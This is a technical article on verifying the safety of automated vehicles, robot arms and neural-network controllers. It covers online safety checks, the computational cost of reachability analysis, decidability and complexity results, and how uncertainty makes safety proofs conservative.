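Althoff and Dolan tested their method on a Cadillac SRX that Carnegie Mellon University had converted for automated driving. On a former steelworks site in Pittsburgh, the car performed a double lane change at 7.5 m/s, 14 times over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. The obstacle and the other vehicles were simulated, because a mistake with real ones could have caused a crash.

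The analysis covered three versions of the scene. With an oncoming vehicle 110 to 120 m away at the start, the check approved the lane change. With the vehicle 85 to 95 m away, the check rejected it, and the car's fallback was an earlier plan to stop before the obstacle. In the third version, the oncoming vehicle left its lane after 5.9 s. The approval had assumed it would stay there, so the car needed a new plan, and the computer verified one that would stop the car before the other vehicle could reach it.

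Verifying the 7.5 s manoeuvre took 4.2 s on a laptop, during which the car covers 31.5 m. Althoff and Dolan wrote that if a child stepped into the street, the result would be needed within about 0.1 s, which was not yet possible. They planned to store a few verified evasive manoeuvres for such emergencies.

The runs did not test the whole cycle. Althoff and Dolan could not command the car's acceleration directly, so they drove at constant speed and left out the braking manoeuvre. The reachable set they published starts from a box around the states recorded at the beginning of the runs, which suggests they computed it after the driving. They also left it to future work to confirm the disturbance bounds in extensive test drives. They did establish that an ordinary laptop could analyse a realistic car model with seven state variables in less time than the manoeuvre takes.

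### From seconds to milliseconds

Five years later, Pek, Koschi and Althoff reported computation times about 300 times shorter. Their framework sits between the planner and the controller that steers the car. It takes the first part of the planner's trajectory, adds a fallback manoeuvre that it optimises itself, and checks the two together.

The framework is fast for three reasons. It verifies only the near future, because sets of possible positions grow quickly and a long plan would often be rejected unnecessarily. It designs the fallback manoeuvre by solving separate convex optimisation problems for forward and sideways motion, for which efficient solvers exist. Finally, the engineers work out beforehand how far the car may stray from a planned path, whereas Althoff and Dolan's laptop had to compute this for each manoeuvre, so the two sets of times measure different work.

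Pek and colleagues tested the framework without driving a real car, using one highway scene from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios, and one city scene recorded by BMW. On the highway, a car at 23 m/s follows another vehicle, and a third vehicle may cut in from the next lane. The framework took 16 ms to find a fallback manoeuvre onto the hard shoulder, including 11 ms to predict the other vehicles, 4 ms to plan the manoeuvre and 1 ms to check it. In the city, a pedestrian crosses against a red light 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.8 m/s, and the computation took 14 ms. The cars would travel 37 cm and 19 cm, respectively, during these computations.

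Pek and Althoff followed with 127 driving experiments in a BMW 7 Series. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side. It drove the car towards a foam dummy at about 10 m/s without reacting. After 7 s, the last moment at which a safe manoeuvre was still available, the safety layer took over and stopped the car just in front of the dummy. In another experiment, the car swerved around a foam pedestrian with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², about half that of gravity. The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments. In the three scenarios that Pek and Althoff describe in detail, verification took 13, 26 and 23 ms.

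These times do not include any check of the car's deviations from its planned path. Pek and Althoff mention that such deviations could be covered, either by enlarging the obstacles or by computing the car's reachable set, but they left this out of their study. Computing that set took Althoff and Dolan 4.2 s.

The experiments used simple scenes, so Pek and Althoff also applied the check to recordings of a human driving a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon traffic. Of four drives, they reported the one with the most interventions. 101 of the 6,157 checks failed, and after inspecting the failures, they judged 54 to be false alarms.

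| Why the check failed | Failures | Judged to be |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| Sensor data too uncertain | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian stepped into the lane | 3 | justified |
| System had no right-of-way rules | 33 | false alarm |
| Solver failed to find an existing manoeuvre | 14 | false alarm |
| Another vehicle drove off the map | 7 | false alarm |

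If the solver finds no solution or finishes late, the car falls back on its previous plan, perhaps needlessly, but stays safe. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30 per cent. Pek and Althoff conclude that passengers would hardly have noticed. Because the car never actually braked, the recordings cannot show how the drivers behind would have reacted.

In these recordings, predicting the traffic and planning the fallback manoeuvre took an average of 36 ms, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 72 cm. That is well under 0.1 s, which could not be achieved in 2014.

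### A robot arm that recomputes its safe set

The check takes longer if the computer has to find a safe course of action rather than just approve or reject one. Narendra, Saini and colleagues (2026) do this in *CSymPlan* for a robot arm with seven joints that reaches for targets among moving obstacles. They divide the possible positions and velocities of the arm's tip into cells. For every cell and every acceleration, they compute in advance which cells the tip may reach next, allowing for disturbances.

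During operation, a server receives the current obstacles and the target, then works backwards from the target to build a set of cells. At each step, it adds the cells from which some acceleration is certain to lead into the set found so far. If the tip's current cell is in the final set, the server returns a series of accelerations that will bring the tip safely to the target.

On the real arm this took 153 ms on average, and 95 per cent of the answers came within 410 ms. The motors need a new command every millisecond, so the arm works through a stock of certified commands while the server computes more. Before using each command, the control program compares the arm's actual position and velocity with those for which the server certified the command. If they differ too much, the program discards the command as stale, which happened about once per trial. The arm reached its target in 27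 of 30 trials and stopped without a collision in the other three.

Narendra and colleagues also compared the method with five others in simulation on the same tasks. A violation means the arm hit something, entered the safety margin around an obstacle or exceeded a set limit.

| Method | Reached target | Violation | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSymPlan | 94% | 0% | 155 ms |
| Numerical optimisation over a short horizon | 91% | 3.3% | 38 ms |
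| Random sampling of command sequences | 88% | 5.3% | 22 ms |
| Neural network trained on successful runs | 86% | 6.0% | 1.4 ms |
| Safety filter with a control barrier function | 83% | 1.3% | 3.1 ms |
| Path search followed by tracking | 74% | 9.3% | 210 ms |

CSymPlan had no violations, but most of the other methods were at least four times faster. The safety filter had the next fewest violations and used a fiftieth of CSymPlan's computing time, but it often got stuck in mazes because it corrects each movement without looking for a route.

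### What the guarantee leaves out

Narendra and colleagues state that their guarantee does not apply when the server finds no certified action. The arm then holds its last certified position, which is sensible, but nobody has proved that a motionless arm is safe from a moving obstacle. In the induction for cars, by contrast, every refusal leaves the car with a fallback manoeuvre that has already passed a check against moving traffic.

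The guarantee also no longer holds if the surroundings change before the next certified answer. The arm's obstacle map updates ten times a second, and CSymPlan treats the obstacles as fixed between updates. On average, the map was 78 ms old when a request was sent, and the answer took another 153 ms. In those 231 ms, an object moving at 0.2 m/s covers 4.6 cm, which is more than the arm's average closest distance to an obstacle, 4.3 cm. Only the safety margin around each obstacle allows for such movement.

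The systems for cars do allow for movement between checks, because they predict where each road user could go. The prediction fails if someone breaks a rule it relies on, as the oncoming vehicle did in Althoff and Dolan's third scene. The car then has to find a new plan in time, and the induction does not guarantee that one exists.

Objects the sensors miss are a problem for all of these systems. CSymPlan's certificate relies on a correct obstacle map, and Narendra and colleagues leave hidden areas and errors in depth measurement to future work. Althoff and Dolan assume the sensors detect every relevant road user. Pek and Althoff assume the sensors detect an obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view, which does not cover a child hidden behind a parked van.

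The model can also be wrong or incomplete. CSymPlan's guarantee holds only if the real errors in measurement and motion stay within the bounds used to build the table of cells. The guarantee covers only the tip of the arm and the tool it holds, so a certified movement could still drive the elbow into an obstacle.

### The case for checking during operation

The main argument for online verification is that nobody can list all traffic situations in advance. Pek, Koschi and Althoff support it with a rough count in which 63 numbers describe a scene: four for each of ten other road users, three for each of five lanes and eight for the car itself. If each number can take only 20 values, there are 20⁶³, or about 10⁸², different scenes, which they say is more than the number of atoms in the universe. Road testing does not solve the problem either. They cite an estimate that a self-driving car would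 have to cover 440 million km to show with 95 per cent confidence that it drives better than people do, and they add that every major software change would require driving that distance again.

There are too many possible scenes to test each one or store an answer for it. An offline proof can cover infinitely many cases without listing them, as the theorem about the braking car does for gaps and speeds. The harder problem for an offline proof is describing all the scenes in one model, because road layouts and the number and kinds of road users vary so much. An online check needs a model of only the scene in front of the car.

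Online checking also lets engineers replace or retrain the planner without repeating the safety argument, because it checks each plan rather than the program that produced it. The BMW test with the foam dummy is good evidence for this, since the designers deliberately made that planner as bad as they could. Pek, Koschi and Althoff expect that manufacturers would have to certify only the safety layer. Their prototype modules total a few thousand lines of code, which they consider small enough for model checking.

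Safety then depends entirely on that layer. The 14 solver failures in the Munich recordings were harmless because they led to refusals, but a fault that made the layer accept an unsafe plan would leave the car with no verified way out.

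## Why do continuous states and actions make verification expensive?

A program can verify a traffic-light controller with 1,000 possible states by examining each state at most once. It starts from the allowed starting states, follows every transition and stops when it finds no new states. The controller is safe if none of the states reached is a failure state.

The braking car has infinitely many states even if its gap is known to lie between 49 and 50 m, so a search of this kind would never finish. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) describes an exception, in which the states fall into finitely many classes whose members all behave alike, so a program can check each class as if it were a single state. This works for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks. The states of vehicles and robots can rarely be divided this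 way, so their verifiers cover the state space with approximate cells or sets.

### The size of a grid

The most direct way to cover a continuous space is with a grid. For the car, 101 points for the gap and 101 for the speed make 10,201 combinations, which a computer can handle easily. Each additional state variable multiplies that number by 101.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory at 4 bytes per point |
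|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 41 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 4 megabytes |
| 4 | 104 million | 416 megabytes |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 4.2 terabytes |
| 12 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 trillion terabytes |

The quadrotor in the ARCH-COMP competition has twelve state variables, so nobody will verify it on a full grid of this kind.

Refining a grid also takes much more computation. Halving the spacing in n dimensions produces about 2ⁿ times as many points. A Hamilton-Jacobi solver must also take shorter time steps on a finer grid, because it becomes unstable if changes in V travel too many cells in one step. Weekly and Bayen limit this distance to three quarters of a cell. Halving the spacing therefore doubles the number of time steps, and the total work grows about 16-fold in three dimensions and 128-fold in six.

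### Covering the space between grid points

Checking a condition at every grid point doesn't prove that it holds between them unless the engineer can bound how fast the checked function changes. A Lipschitz constant L is such a bound, meaning that the function's values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. If every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and the function exceeds Lτ at every grid point, then it is positive everywhere.

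For the car, we check V = g − v²/14, the gap left after braking in the worst case. V changes by 1 m for every metre of gap and, at speeds up to 20 m/s, by at most 20/7, or 2.86 m, for every metre per second. On a grid with a spacing of 1 m and 1 m/s, every state is within 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s of a grid point, so V can be at most 1.93 m lower than at that point. If V is 2 m at a grid point, all the states around it are therefore safe, but if V is 1 m, the check is inconclusive. A spacing ten times finer reduces this margin to 0.19 m but needs about a hundred times as many points.

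The mesh size τ thus has to be smaller than the safety margin divided by L. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, apply this to neural-network controllers under random disturbances. Their certificate is a function V, also a neural network, whose value has to fall on average at every step until the system reaches its target. At each grid point, the verifier checks that the expected value after one step is lower than the current value by more than τK, where

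K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1),

and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. The formula follows from moving the state by τ and adding up the consequences. The certificate's current value changes by at most τL_V. The action changes by at most τL_π, so the next state moves by at most τL_f(1 + L_π), and the certificate's value there changes by at most L_V times as much.

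Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent in a 3-by-3-unit square divided into nine rooms, and observed values of L_V up to 5. Suppose L_f is 1 and L_π is 2. Then, with L_V at 5, K is 20, and if the certificate falls by 0.1 per step, τ has to be below 0.005. That takes about 600 points along each side, or 360,000 in total. With six state variables, even 600 points per axis would give a grid of about 5 × 10¹⁶ points.

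Smaller Lipschitz constants allow a wider mesh, so Žikelić and colleagues penalise large ones during training. But a controller with a small constant cannot react abruptly to a small change in state. For example, a car controller that switches from cruising to full braking at a precise gap needs a large constant.

### What undecidability rules out

Reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so no algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a hybrid system can reach a given set of states.

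In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) looked for the point at which this happens. They studied systems that switch between finitely many modes, where each mode keeps each continuous variable's rate of change within a fixed interval. In their example, the water in a tank rises at 1 to 3 cm/s or falls at 2 to 4 cm/s, depending on a valve. Reachability is decidable for these systems if a variable is reset whenever its interval changes and the system never compares two variables that follow different rates. The algorithm then needs memory polynomial in the size of the system's description, although it may take exponential time.

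Without the reset, reachability is undecidable even for systems with only clocks and one stopwatch, a variable that either increases at rate 1 or stays constant. The proof uses such a system to simulate a simple computer with two counters. An algorithm that decided reachability could then decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Physical systems usually violate the reset condition. For example, a car's speed does not jump to a new value when the brakes engage.

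A time limit does not always help, because a model may switch modes any number of times within a second. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that reachability within a time limit is decidable for the same class if no rate is negative, even without resets, but undecidable if both positive and negative rates are allowed. The decidable version is NEXPTIME-complete, according to *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012), so the worst cases take more than polynomial time.

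Allowing a small numerical error helps much more. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) limits both the time and the number of mode changes and chooses a tolerance δ. For almost all dynamics that occur in practice, an algorithm can then always return either "safe", which is exact, or "δ-unsafe", which means that some change of up to δ in the formulas describing the system would make it fail. With a tolerance of 1 cm, the algorithm might reject a car that stops 5 mm from the obstacle, which most engineers would accept.

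Undecidability therefore means that no tool can finish with the exact answer for every hybrid system. It still allows proofs about particular systems, such as the short one for the braking car, and sound tools that sometimes return "unknown", such as those in the competition.

### What NP-completeness means for neural networks

Checking a single pass through a neural network is decidable but can still take very long. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, consider a network of ReLU units with linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. The task is to decide whether some allowed input produces an output that meets the output constraints. If those constraints describe a dangerous action and no such input exists, the network never commands that action on an allowed input.

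Each ReLU unit is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning zero. Once the verifier fixes which units are active, the network is linear, and linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. A correct pattern can be checked in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

To show that it is among the hardest problems in NP, Sälzer and Lange translate logical puzzles into networks. Inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network has to detect whether they are true-or-false values. The expression

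max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

does this, because between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. Katz and colleagues had announced the result in 2017, but their version of this test also accepted intermediate values, and Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof. They also showed that one layer is enough to make the problem hard, while a fixed limit on the number of ReLU units makes it polynomial.

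The problem can also be hard when there are few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it remains NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer. In the networks built for the proof, the output either reaches zero somewhere or stays at ½ or above everywhere. If L bounds the slope of such a network, evaluating it at slightly more than L evenly spaced points would show which case holds. These networks can therefore be hard to check only if L is enormous, which is possible in a deep network because every layer can multiply the slope.

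A controller runs its network repeatedly. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study whether a network of width four, repeatedly fed its own output, can reach a given region within T steps. This problem is NP-complete when the verifier's running time is measured against T itself. It is NEXP-complete when running time is measured against the number of digits in T, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from depth and the number of steps rather than from width.

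These results concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks that solve logical puzzles or imitate computers, which braking controllers are not trained to do. In practice, verification is also easier when the input set is small. If a unit's input lies between 2 and 5 for every state in the set, the unit is always active, and the verifier can skip the case where it is inactive. This helps explain why smaller starting sets made some competition problems solvable.

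The theory forces tool builders to choose between complete and incomplete verifiers. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier always reaches a definite answer, but it has to split the problem into cases and may need exponentially many. An incomplete verifier solves an easier, approximate version of the problem in polynomial time, but sometimes cannot give an answer.

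### Choosing among infinitely many actions

Continuous actions are often less of a problem than continuous states, but they can still add a lot of computation. At every grid point and time step, a Hamilton-Jacobi solver has to find the action that raises ∇V · f most against the worst disturbance. Trying ten values for each of a drone's four rotor commands would take 10,000 trials per point, or 10 billion per time step on a grid of a million points.

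If the dynamics are linear in the action, the solver can skip the trials. The part of ∇V · f that depends on the action then has the form

c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₘuₘ,

where cᵢ is the change in the rate of V for each unit of uᵢ. If every uᵢ has its own lower and upper limit, the possible actions form a box. The solver picks the upper limit where cᵢ is positive and the lower limit where it is negative, so a best action always lies at a corner. With four rotor commands it only has to look at four signs and need not even compare the 16 corners. For the car, the coefficient of the acceleration is −v/7, which is negative while the car is moving, and the best action is full braking.

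This shortcut doesn't work if the action enters the dynamics in a more complicated way. For example, a car's tyres lose grip beyond a certain steering angle, so the largest angle may not turn the car fastest. Each state then needs its own optimisation. Missing the best action makes V too low, which only makes the result more conservative than necessary, but missing the worst disturbance makes V too high, so a dangerous state may be labelled safe. The search for the worst disturbance therefore needs a guaranteed bound, while the search for the best action can be approximate.

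The corner rule can also fail for a controller that holds each action for a fixed time, because V at the next state may not be linear in the action. To handle this problem in a walking robot, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) trains a neural network to propose the safest action. The filter adjusts only three commands (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate) to keep the search small, and leaves the joints to an existing walking controller. Training then takes less computation, but the filter cannot use evasive movements that the walking controller cannot produce.

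### Propagating sets

For a given controller, a tool can avoid the grid by computing how one set of states moves. This set is often a zonotope, which is defined by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. It contains every point you can get by multiplying each generator by its own number between −1 and 1 and adding the results to the centre.

For the car that starts with a gap of 50 to 52 m and a speed of 19 to 20 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², the starting set has the centre (51, 19.5) and the generators (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). After one second, the centre has moved to (34.5, 13.5). The first generator is unchanged, but the second has become (−0.5, 0.5), because a car that starts faster ends up closer to the obstacle. The disturbance can change the gap by up to 0.5 m and the speed by up to 1 m/s, which adds the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 1).

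The resulting set covers the same ranges as the rectangle computed earlier, with gaps from 32.5 to 36.5 m and speeds from 12 to 15 m/s. But it correctly excludes the combination of 32.5 m and 12 m/s, since at that gap it contains only speeds from 13 to 15 m/s. It is still an over-approximation, because the true speed at that gap is always 15 m/s.

In twelve dimensions, a zonotope with 60 generators takes only 732 numbers to store, and moving it one step under linear dynamics takes several thousand multiplications. But engineers learn only whether this controller is safe from this starting set, whereas a grid would give them a map of all safe states. If the dynamics are nonlinear, the error of the linear approximation also enlarges the set at every step. Splitting the starting set reduces the error but brings back the exponential growth in computation, because halving the range of each of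 the twelve variables produces 4,096 pieces.

Weekly and Bayen also mention a group of methods that compute V for one state at a time, without a grid. For nonlinear systems, some of these methods treat the error of a linear model as an extra disturbance, which keeps the answer conservative even in high dimensions. They suit a controller that only needs to check whether its current state is safe, but they don't show where the boundary lies.

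### Splitting the system or the task

If a system with six variables consists of two independent halves, engineers can compute a value function for each. The two three-dimensional grids have about two million points in total, instead of a trillion. If the halves affect each other, engineers can treat each half's influence on the other as a disturbance, but this makes the result more cautious.

Even without any such influence, the split can miss safe manoeuvres. Suppose the car is 26 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It needs 28.6 m to stop but, by Pek and Althoff's figures, only 24.7 m to swerve into the next lane. The forward calculation shows that the car cannot avoid reaching the obstacle's position, and the sideways calculation shows that it is already in the obstacle's lane. Neither can show that the car will have left the lane by then, so the combined result is "unsafe". A grid over all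 four variables would detect the swerve, but it needs 104 million points instead of 20,402.

Žikelić and colleagues split the task instead of the state. In their nine-room environment, they first tried to train a single controller for the whole route, but could not verify one. They then trained a separate controller for each move between rooms, with a limit of four hours per move, and found a verified route of three moves.

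Because the disturbances are random, each proof gives a minimum probability of success, and these probabilities multiply along the route. The verified minimum was 75.1 per cent for moving from the first room to the second and 71.4 per cent from the second to the third, which gives a minimum of 53.6 per cent for both moves together. A single controller trained for both moves had a verified minimum of 57.7 per cent. Splitting the task therefore weakened the guarantee for these two moves, but it was the only approach that produced a guarantee for the full route.

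### Learning the value function

A neural network can also store the value function. Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach (2021) trains one to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation by reducing the difference between the equation's two sides at sampled states. The memory required then depends on the size of the network and no longer grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Weekly and Bayen note that some later versions also take observations of the surroundings as input, so the safe set can change during operation, and others correct the learned function with small grid calculations.

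Weekly and Bayen describe such functions as fast to evaluate but harder to certify. Like a learned barrier certificate, the function is only a candidate until someone verifies it, because it may be positive inside the backward reachable tube even if its error at the sampled states is small. A proof can use a fine mesh or a neural-network verifier, but the computation then grows exponentially again.

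Žikelić and colleagues build this check into training. One program trains the controller and the certificate, and another checks the certificate over the whole state space. If the check fails at some states, those states are added to the training data and the cycle repeats. The guarantee comes entirely from the checking program, so it does not depend on how the network was trained.

Statistical testing requires less computation. Engineers can randomly sample states that the network labels safe and simulate the system from each one. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand such states lead to failure under the tested conditions. This calculation does not depend on the number of state variables, but simulations cannot prove that a particular state is safe.

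### A grid solver fast enough to run on a robot

Weekly and Bayen's solver, published in November 2026, keeps the full grid and runs on a graphics processor. It gains most of its speed by combining many small operations into one, storing the whole grid in the processor's fast cache, and using 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers. At the same precision and on the same hardware, it is 5.9 to 17.5 times faster than a widely used library from Stanford.

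The measurements were made on a workstation card and on the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer designed for use inside robots. The drifter is a vehicle that moves through wind, and in the pursuit problems one vehicle tries to avoid capture by another.

| Problem | Points per axis | Total points | Workstation | Jetson Thor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D drifter, constant wind | 200 | 40,000 | 6.8 ms | 18.6 ms |
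| 2D drifter, varying wind | 200 | 40,000 | 13.6 ms | 37.1 ms |
| 3D pursuit | 51 | 133,000 | 8.9 ms | 28.9 ms |
| 3D pursuit | 101 | 1.03 million | 102 ms | 355 ms |
| 4D pursuit | 31 | 924,000 | 16.4 ms | 53.9 ms |
| 4D pursuit | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms | not listed |

The workstation can recompute the 3D tube 112 times a second on the coarser grid, and the embedded computer 35 times. This weakens Derajić's objection that the standard method is too slow to repeat for every new environment, at least for systems with two or three state variables and a modest grid. A computation on Borquez's grid of 5.1 million points for a three-variable robot would probably still take most of a second.

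In four dimensions, the fast result depends on a coarse grid. A grid of 31 points covering gaps from 0 to 100 m would have a spacing of 3.3 m. Increasing the number to 51 per axis makes the calculation 13.5 times slower, so it produces only four or five results a second. Weekly and Bayen say that the exponential growth is unchanged and that "we only move the constants". Above four dimensions, they recommend decomposition or learned value functions. At the speed of the larger 4D calculation, a six-variable grid of a trillion points would take about ten hours, even without the additional time steps, and would need about 200 times the card's memory.

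In the 3D pursuit problem, the solver's tube and the Stanford library's differ by 4 cells out of about 11,200. In four dimensions, with both programs at their default settings, the solver's tube is 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller. Weekly and Bayen trace this gap to different numerical choices, mainly at the edge of the grid, and it shrinks to at most 0.6 per cent when both programs use the same ones. If a safety filter's tube is too small, the filter treats some dangerous states as safe. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band around the boundary as uncertain.

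Weekly and Bayen have used the solver in a closed loop only in simulation, where it assigned six drones to three fires under changing wind. Each update took 4 ms on the workstation and about 10 ms on the Jetson, which drew 31 watts. They have not yet tested it as a safety filter on a system whose disturbances change during the mission.

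## Why does uncertainty make the answers conservative?

Even a verifier with unlimited computing power would reject some safe behaviour, because engineers don't know in advance which roads, gusts and drivers a car will meet. An offline proof has to cover every environment in its range, including those the car is not in. It must also hold under the most harmful disturbance in each environment, which may never occur. Over-approximation then adds states that cannot occur. Faster computers help only with these added states. To reduce the rest of the caution, engineers need measurements, data or stronger assumptions.

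### One proof for every environment

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, compare offline and online verification for a neural network f in changing surroundings. At time t, the network may receive any input in a set X(t), and its output has to lie in a set Y(t). An online check only has to show that

f(X(t)) ⊆ Y(t),

where f(X(t)) contains the outputs for all inputs in X(t). Offline, the engineers do not know which pair of sets will apply, so they have to prove

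f(∪ₜ X(t)) ⊆ ∩ₜ Y(t).

An offline proof has to show that every input that can occur at any time produces an output that is acceptable at all times. If the network keeps learning in service, the proof also has to hold for every version it might become. For an object detector that processes video, the proof would have to cover every image the camera might deliver, while the online check covers only the current one.

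Even an ideal controller can fail the offline condition. Suppose the car must brake at 7 to 8 m/s² when it is 20 m from the obstacle, but at no more than 2 m/s² when it is 100 m away, to avoid surprising the driver behind. The intersection of these two ranges is empty, so no controller can pass.

The union and the intersection discard the information about which requirement belongs to which input. Engineers can keep this information by treating the environment as a variable e and proving f(X(e)) ⊆ Y(e) for every e. The theorem about the braking car treats the gap this way. But each additional variable adds computation to the proof, and the controller can adapt only to variables it can measure.

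The controller may not be able to measure road grip. The proof so far assumed that the car can always brake at a = 8 m/s². If a may be as low as 4 m/s² on a wet road, and the controller cannot tell how wet the road is, its rule has to use the lower value. With D = 1 m/s² as before, the required distance at 20 m/s rises from 400/14 = 28.6 m to 400/6 = 66.7 m, even on a dry road. At a gap of 28.6 m, the car would have to slow to 13.1 m/s.

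A car that can measure its grip avoids most of this loss. If the measurement gives 8 m/s² with an error of at most 1 m/s², the rule can use 7 m/s², and 33.3 m is enough. The engineers don't need a new proof for this, because the symbolic version holds for every a larger than D.

### Where another driver could go

Sensors can show where another vehicle is, but not what its driver will do next. Althoff and Dolan assume that the vehicle can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit a. If it didn't accelerate, it would be at a known point after t seconds. Full acceleration in one direction would take it ½at² from that point, which is the farthest it can get. Its possible positions therefore fill a circle of radius ½at² around that point.

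With a = 7 m/s², the value in Althoff and Dolan's tests, the radius is 3.5 m after one second, 14 m after two and 31.5 m after three. The area grows with the fourth power of time, so looking ahead twice as far makes it 16 times as large. After three seconds the circle is 63 m across, and hardly any plan on an ordinary road would avoid it.

Althoff and Dolan shrink the set by assuming that other vehicles obey traffic rules. A vehicle may not reverse in its lane, leave the road, enter a lane for oncoming traffic or accelerate beyond a maximum speed, which they set 20 per cent above the speed limit. They also account for the limit that engine power places on acceleration at higher speeds.

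For a vehicle travelling at 7 m/s where the limit is also 7 m/s, the three-second circle extends along the road from 10.5 m behind its present position to 52.5 m ahead. If the vehicle may not reverse, the rear end of the set moves to 3.5 m ahead, where the vehicle would stop under full braking. A maximum speed of 8.4 m/s brings the front end back to about 25 m ahead. The rule about lanes reduces the width from 63 m to that of the lanes the vehicle may use.

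Leaving out a rule only enlarges the set of places a road user is predicted to reach, so the verification stays sound. Assuming a rule that the road user then breaks is dangerous, because the set no longer contains everywhere they can reach. Althoff and Dolan's system therefore stops applying a rule to a road user as soon as the sensors detect a violation. If a pedestrian crosses where there is no crosswalk, the system stops assuming that this pedestrian will keep to pavements and crosswalks. If a vehicle's reversing lights come on, the system allows for backward movement. In Althoff and Dolan's third scene, the oncoming vehicle left its lane, and its predicted positions then suddenly covered much of the test car's lane.

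Cutting forbidden regions out of a reachable set can also leave in states that a system can reach only by breaking the rules. In a no-passing zone, for example, a position in the correct lane may be legal in itself even though a vehicle could get there only by overtaking illegally. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) compares this cutting with a method that tests whole behaviours against the rules and encloses only the legal ones.

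Some planners combine cautious and less cautious predictions. *SanDRA* uses the most likely trajectories of other vehicles to decide whether a manoeuvre respects the traffic rules, but it uses the full sets of their possible positions to rule out collisions. A wrong prediction of the most likely trajectory can therefore make the car break a traffic rule, but it does not affect the protection against collisions.

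### An opponent that knows too much

Worst-case analysis can also assume that the disturbance depends on things that could not affect it in reality. For example, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats wind as if it could depend on the controller's current action.

In *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) study how much it matters whether an adversary can see the exact state. Their models have finitely many states, and the adversary chooses actions while chance decides what follows. They compare an adversary who sees the exact state to a Mastermind player who already knows the secret code, which makes the game trivial. In their nine-state example, this adversary can reach the bad outcome with certainty by choosing different actions in two states that look the same from outside. An adversary who has to rely on observations succeeds with a probability of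 at least 0.65 but less than 0.70. If the specification allows a probability of up to 0.70, the usual analysis, which assumes the adversary sees the exact state, rejects the system even though it meets the specification.

No algorithm can settle this question for every such model, because the best adversary may need to remember everything it has observed. Bork and colleagues compute an upper bound instead. They represent the adversary's knowledge as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. They analyse a finite set of beliefs and interpolate between them for the rest. The adversary's best chance of success is a convex function of the belief, so a straight line between two points on its graph never lies below it, and the interpolated value is never too low. Adding beliefs tightens the bound.

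*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) reports winning probabilities for a children's board game in which the players try to pick 16 pieces of fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die and the best strategy, they win with a probability of 63.1 per cent. If the probability of each face may lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, the figure falls to 43.2 per cent when every throw uses the probabilities least favourable to the players, and rises to 79.6 per cent when every throw uses the most favourable ones. The error on a single throw is small, but its effect accumulates over a game of more than 20 rounds.

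Missing information had a much smaller effect in this game. In a variant where somebody removes fruit before the start, the players win 66.6 per cent of the time if they can see what is left on the trees and 66.0 per cent if they cannot. Here the players lack information and want the good outcome, so an analysis that lets them see everything is too optimistic. Engineers can safely assume that the disturbance depends on information unavailable to it, but assuming this of the controller can overstate how safe the system is.

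### The wrapping effect

Over-approximation can make the computed set grow even when there is no disturbance. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses a classical example in which every state moves in a circle around the origin. The starting states form a square with sides of 0.1, centred 1 unit from the origin. The true reachable set is always this square rotated about the origin.

A tool that can store only boxes with sides parallel to the axes has to draw a new box around the turned square. After a turn of 45°, the square stands on one corner and is as wide as its diagonal, so the new box is √2 times as wide as the old one. At the next step the tool turns the whole box, including its four empty corners, and draws another box around that. After eight steps, or one full turn, the width has grown by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16, from 0.1 to 1.6, although every state is back where it started.

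Smaller steps widen the box more over a full turn. Each turn by an angle θ of up to 90° multiplies the width of a square box by cos θ + sin θ, so sixteen steps of 22.5° multiply it by 72. Four steps of 90° do not widen the box, because a square turned by 90° fits the old box exactly.

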